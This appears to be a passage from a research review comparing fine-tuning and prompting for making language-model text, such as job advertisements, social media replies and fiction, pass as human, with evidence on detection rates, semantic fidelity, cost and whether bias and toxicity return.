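*Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) measures inclusive wording and text quality together. It reports that Polish and multilingual models fine-tuned to make texts gender-inclusive did so much better than models without this training. The fine-tuned models made few unnecessary edits but missed some necessary ones. Their output scored above 90 on two measures of text overlap, but editing leaves most of a text unchanged, so these scores are weak evidence that a newly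 written advertisement would look human.

### Consistency and cost

Prompting costs nothing up front, but the model has to process the extra text with every request. If fine-tuning costs $F$, the prompt adds $k$ tokens and each token costs $p$, then fine-tuning becomes cheaper after

$$n = \frac{F}{k\,p}$$

requests. Suppose that fine-tuning costs $50 and a million tokens cost $1. A 20-token instruction would stay cheaper for the first 2.5 million advertisements, but a prompt with 5,000 tokens of examples would stay cheaper for only 10,000. Discounts for repeated prompt text, or extra charges for hosting a custom model, would shift the balance towards prompting. Reasoning before each answer would shift it the other way.

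For most employers, the cost of checking the output probably matters more. They have to recheck a prompt whenever the model changes and, given Karvonen and Marks' results, perhaps whenever they use a new company description. A fine-tuned model doesn't depend on the user remembering the right instruction, but it can also behave differently in a new setting, as the side-by-side ratings showed. Its owner also has to repeat the training when the provider retires the underlying model.

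The two methods can also work together. Ganguli and colleagues suggest asking a model to avoid bias, collecting its answers and then fine-tuning it on those answers paired with the original questions. The model could then give similar answers without the instruction, saving the computation needed to process it each time. For job advertisements, this would provide low-bias examples without a large pool of real ones, but training on machine-written text might make the model's advertisements less realistic.

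## Tests of whether fine-tuned text passes as human

The fine-tuned models of 2022 wrote job advertisements that passed as human almost every time, but only in tests with a simple discriminator and a small human check. Researchers have since run harder tests on newer models, using social media replies, fiction and private messages, but not job advertisements. Most found that fine-tuning makes text more human-like than prompting alone does, although a discriminator trained on the model's own output can usually still detect the fine-tuned text.

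### What a detection rate can show

If a discriminator sees equal numbers of human and generated texts, the highest accuracy it could reach is

$$A_{\max} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \mathrm{TV}\right), \qquad \mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left|P(y) - Q(y)\right|$$

where $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ are the probabilities of text $y$ in human and generated writing. TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

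An accuracy of 80% therefore means that the total variation distance is at least 0.6, while 55% means only that it is at least 0.1. In the second case, the true value could be much larger if the discriminator is weak.

### Replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough of these tests. It used nine open-weight models, eight with 4 to 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Each model imitated particular users by writing one-sentence replies to real posts. The test covered 250 users on X, 492 on Reddit and 59 groups of similar accounts on Bluesky, with 20 replies for each user or group.

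The discriminator was a version of BERT trained on the generated replies and an equal number of real messages, then tested on messages it had not seen. This test is much harder to pass than the 2022 one, in which the discriminator was trained mostly on the unchanged model's advertisements.

The team tried five settings, each of which kept everything from the one before and added something new.

| Setting | What it adds | Change in detection accuracy |
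|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The post and a request for a short reply | – |
| Persona | A description of the user, written by GPT-4o | Little change, sometimes a slight rise |
| Style examples | Ten of the user's earlier replies | Down 2 to 6 points |
| Retrieved context | Earlier posts by the user on related subjects | Down 2 to 10 points |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on the full training set | Down for some models, up for others |

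With the persona prompt, the discriminator was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. In each base model's best setting, it was right roughly 75% to 85% of the time, although the paper's introduction and discussion give 70% to 80%. The 70-billion-parameter model was no harder to detect than the small ones.

Instruction-tuned models started out easier to detect than base models and improved more with the later steps. Fine-tuning made replies from several instruction-tuned models harder to detect, but it made replies from some base models noticeably easier to detect.

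Pagan and colleagues always added fine-tuning last, so they never compared it alone with a zero-shot prompt. Their result shows what fine-tuning adds for a model that already has a persona, ten examples and relevant earlier posts, which may already supply much of what fine-tuning would teach. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) found this kind of overlap, since adding a written biography of the user no longer helped once they had fine-tuned a model on people's reply histories.

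The experimental set-up may also have made the models' text easier to detect. The models had to write one sentence, while real users write as much or as little as they like, and word count was one of the more useful clues on Bluesky and Reddit.

### Sounding human and saying the same thing

Pagan and colleagues also measured semantic fidelity. They turned each generated reply and the user's real reply into vectors that represent their meaning, then calculated the cosine of the angle between the vectors. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means the replies have little in common.

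The settings that best evaded detection had lower fidelity than the persona prompt. To study this further, the team had each model write 20 candidate replies per post and chose one in two ways. One method picked the candidate closest in meaning to the user's real reply, and the other picked the candidate that a separate classifier scored as most likely to be human.

| Platform | Persona prompt | Best setting for evading detection | Best setting, chosen for meaning | Best setting, chosen to look human |
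|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| X | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

*Median similarity to the real reply, using the figures in the paper's main text where they differ from its captions. One caption gives 0.26 instead of 0.28 for Bluesky. The comparison that produced the last two columns also gives slightly higher scores for the persona prompt, 0.36 on Bluesky and 0.19 on X.*

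Choosing the most human-looking candidate lowered detection accuracy by another 5 to 10 points for most models, though never to 50%. Pagan and colleagues conclude that human-likeness and semantic fidelity are competing goals.

The results only partly support the claim that making replies hard to detect conflicts with matching the meaning of the real reply. The two selection methods chose the same candidate 5% to 10% of the time. Chance would produce 5%, and competing goals should have produced less. Choosing for meaning also left the replies about as hard to detect as before, and sometimes harder. The two qualities therefore look almost unrelated within a batch of candidates. A developer could not use the method that chooses for meaning, because it needs the real reply.

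The similarity score also favours bland replies. Represent each reply as a vector of length 1, and let $m$ be the average of all the replies that people might write to a post. A fixed reply $v$ then has an average similarity to a real one of

$$\mathbb{E}[v \cdot u] = v \cdot m \le \lVert m \rVert$$

where $u$ is a randomly chosen human reply. A reply that points in the same direction as $m$ reaches the maximum, $\lVert m \rVert$. But if $v$ is itself a random human reply, the average similarity is only $\lVert m \rVert^2$, which is smaller unless everyone writes the same thing. If $\lVert m \rVert$ is 0.5, a reply in the middle of the range could average 0.5, while a second genuine reply would average 0.25.

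If a model began to write replies as varied as people's, its similarity score could fall even if the replies were no less sensible. Pagan and colleagues do not report how similar two people's replies to the same post are, which would be a useful benchmark.

The evidence of a real loss of meaning is better for languages that a model knows poorly. Schwager and colleagues compared prompted and fine-tuned versions of three instruction-tuned models, giving both versions the same biography and reply history in the prompt. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. BLEU measures overlap in words and phrases with the real reply, so higher is better. Semantic distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so lower is better.

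| Language | BLEU, prompted | BLEU, fine-tuned | Distance, prompted | Distance, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.053 | 0.083 | 0.420 | 0.397 |
| German | 0.065 | 0.095 | 0.509 | 0.504 |
| Luxembourgish | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.579 | 0.605 |

Fine-tuning brought English text closer to the real replies in both wording and meaning, but in Luxembourgish all three models moved closer in wording and further away in meaning. This is probably less of a concern for employers who advertise in English than for those who need advertisements in a small language.

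Semantic fidelity also matters less for advertisements than for simulated users. A good advertisement for a plumber has to describe the right job, but it does not have to resemble the one a particular employer wrote.

### Studies in which fine-tuning beat prompting

The test most similar to Pagan and colleagues' gave a more favourable result. Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, had Qwen3 8B reply to posts on X in English and German. The prompted and fine-tuned versions both received three of the user's earlier exchanges, and the fine-tuned one was also trained on 5,000 examples.

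The team then trained classifiers to sort replies into human, prompted and fine-tuned. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a category's replies that the classifier finds with the share of its picks that are correct. In English, the best classifier scored 0.80 for prompted replies, 0.64 for fine-tuned ones and 0.65 for human ones. Random guessing would score about 0.33, so fine-tuned replies were harder to recognise than prompted ones but still detectable. Prompted replies were more cheerful than human ones and had more complex sentences.

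The effect is much larger in fiction. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. Both groups wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. In the prompting condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, including 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style.

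For the fine-tuning condition, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and split them into passages of 250 to 650 words. They paired each passage with a summary and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author. Readers then saw one human-written passage and one AI-generated passage without knowing which was which.

| Readers | Question | Chose prompted AI | Chose fine-tuned AI |
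|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |

*The percentages for prompted AI are converted from the paper's odds ratios.*

The readers judged style and quality, not whether a person had written the passage, so the evidence on passing as human comes from Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. That 3% is one passage out of 30, so the true rate could be as high as about 17%. The conditions also differed in other ways besides training, since the prompted passages came from three models and covered 50 authors, but these differences are unlikely to explain a fall from 97% to 3%.

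*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used about ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Seven acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight Qwen model beat giving it retrieved messages in 61% of direct comparisons, and doing both beat retrieval alone in 69%. Pagan and colleagues' last step similarly added fine-tuning to retrieval, but here the addition clearly helped.

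Fine-tuning mainly improved the style of everyday chat, while retrieval helped more with opinions. When asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned model gave a short, casual answer, and the model with retrieved messages named specific films in less personal wording. The acquaintances still preferred the volunteer's real replies to any model's.

Other studies used looser definitions of human-likeness. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) started from transcripts of Turing tests, in which a judge chats with a person and a model and decides which is the person. They used GPT-5 to identify traits that distinguished the people from the models, then combined 16 traits into a score. They had several models write 12,600 dialogues and trained instruction-tuned models to prefer the higher-scoring ones. Unlike in the job-advertisement experiment, the examples were machine-written, but both studies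 used a score to choose what the models should imitate.

In the main test, 69 people playing doctors chatted with pairs of simulated patients and judged which seemed more human, with partial credit for uncertain answers. The trained version of Qwen2.5 14B won 61.8% of its comparisons, and the untrained version, given the same persona prompts, won 53.6%. Each version had a little over 200 comparisons, so the gap is suggestive but not conclusive. Because no real person took part as a patient, these percentages measure how human each version seemed relative to other simulated patients, not how often it passed as human.

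The score gives the most weight to brief, casual replies but subtracts points for natural, idiomatic phrasing, so a model trained hard enough on it might learn to sound less natural.

*Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (Marquardt and Brule, 2025) is about giving voice assistants a conversational tone. After fine-tuning on only 100 examples, most versions of a small Llama model gave conversational answers over 90% of the time, while the unchanged models often ignored a system prompt that asked for this tone. However, an answer counted as conversational if it scored at least 60 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, which is based only on sentence and word length. The researchers had also used this scale to choose the training examples. Their result is good evidence that a few examples can teach a measurable style, but it provides little evidence about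 whether the answers would pass as human.

### What could reconcile the results

Differences between starting models probably explain much of the disagreement. The most favourable results come mainly from instruction-tuned models, which Pagan and colleagues also found to benefit most.

| Study | Starting model | Judge | Effect of fine-tuning on human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pagan and colleagues | Base models | BERT, trained on the models' replies | Mixed, often negative |
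| Pagan and colleagues | Instruction-tuned models | BERT, trained on the models' replies | Mixed, often positive |
| Münker and colleagues | Instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B | Classifiers trained on the model's replies | Positive, but replies still detectable |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Instruction-tuned GPT-4o | Ready-made detectors | Strongly positive |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Acquaintances | Positive, but worse than real replies |
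| Hasan and colleagues | Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 14B | People chatting with the model | Positive |

Instruction tuning tends to give a model a polite, even style, which fine-tuning on human text can remove. A base model has less of this style to begin with, so further training may add new quirks without removing many old ones. This is further reason to suspect that part of the 2022 gain in realism came from a change of starting model.

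Fiction may have seemed to pass much more easily than social media replies because it faced a weaker detector. Pangram had not been trained on text from the 30 fine-tuned models, whereas Pagan and colleagues' detector had been trained on replies from the models it was tested on. A detector trained on the imitations of each author might have caught many more of them. But a 450-word passage gives a detector far more evidence than a one-sentence reply, so the low detection rate is still impressive.

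Machines can find differences that human judges miss. In the Turing-test transcripts that Hasan and colleagues used, the people who held the conversations identified the human 54.6% of the time. A simple classifier using GPT-5's ratings of 32 traits was right 77.5% of the time, even though it saw one conversation at a time and the people could compare two. But unlike the people, the classifier had been trained on labelled conversations.

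People judge replies more strictly when they know the writer. Guo and colleagues gave the same task to five strangers who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, and the strangers preferred one model's replies to the real ones. That model had access to old messages but was not fine-tuned. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a leading model passed a Turing test in Finland, and that the result depends on the prompt and on how much the judges know about AI.

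Prompting may be enough to fool people in a short chat. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), a prompted system with access to ten years of one researcher's messages imitated that researcher in front of friends and colleagues, who picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. That is not significantly different from guessing, but with so few rounds, the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%.

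Genre also matters, though not in a simple way. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested six models without fine-tuning them. They gave the models five examples of a person's writing and a summary of what to write, then used a classifier to check whether the result seemed to be by the same author as the original text.

| Genre | Matched to the author, six models | Judged human by GPTZero, GPT-4o | Judged human by GPTZero, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
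|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 17% | 54% |
| Online forums | 50–66% | 0.7% | 21% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 0.5% | 19% |

The models imitated individual authors much better in formal genres than in personal ones. But GPTZero, another commercial detector, classified nearly all of GPT-4o's news articles as machine-written, so text can closely resemble an author's work on one measure and fail to pass as human on another.

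Job advertisements follow conventions, as news and business emails do, so they should be fairly easy to imitate. But fine-tuning also works in less formulaic genres, since literary fiction had the lowest detection rate of all. Genre alone is therefore a risky basis for predicting how well a strong discriminator would detect a current model's advertisements.

### Whether human bias and toxicity return

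None of the fine-tuning studies above reports results on gender stereotypes alongside its realism results, so most of the evidence on whether making text more realistic brings back human prejudice and hostility is about toxicity.

Pagan and colleagues found that toxicity was one of the clues that best separated real replies from generated ones. On X and Reddit, it became more important in the settings where generated replies were hardest to detect, partly because other clues had weakened. A model trained to avoid toxic language may therefore be easy to recognise.

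Showing a model examples of human writing can remove this restraint even without fine-tuning. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), about 5% of real users' comments were toxic, and models rarely wrote toxic replies without examples of a user's tweets. With such examples in the prompt, most models tended to be more toxic than the users they were imitating. Gemini models often exceeded the human level.

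Fine-tuning may have a similar effect, but the evidence is weaker. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) compared prompted and fine-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They scored each generated English reply and the matching real reply for offensiveness and hate. With fine-tuning, the correlation between generated and real replies rose from 0.38 to 0.57 for offensiveness and from 0.23 to 0.50 for hate, though the hate scores varied widely between repeated tests. For politicians' posts, the correlation for hate fell.

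A higher correlation means the model was offensive in more of the places where the real users were. Only a comparison of the average scores would show whether the model became more offensive overall. Hasan and colleagues found no general loss of emotional intelligence after training for human-likeness, but they did not test the full range of safety-relevant behaviour. Models also score higher on their measure for sometimes showing impatience.

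In job advertisements, gendered wording is a more likely problem than abuse. Fine-tuning on ordinary human advertisements made GPT-3 less biased, but the same training could make a newer model more biased if it is already less biased than the average employer.

Selecting low-bias advertisements avoids this problem, but it can make the output easier to detect. Suppose that the bias scores of human and generated advertisements both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the generated ones average $\delta$ standard deviations lower. A discriminator that considered only the bias score could then reach an accuracy of

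$$A = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. With a gap of 1.40 standard deviations, as in the earlier invented example of selection, the accuracy would be $\Phi(0.70)$, or 76%.

That detection rate is about as high as the rates for the best base models on social media, but all of these advertisements could still read naturally. In that case, the discriminator would recognise them only because most human advertisements are more biased. Comparing them with human advertisements that have equally low bias scores would remove this clue and show whether the discriminator can recognise them by anything else.
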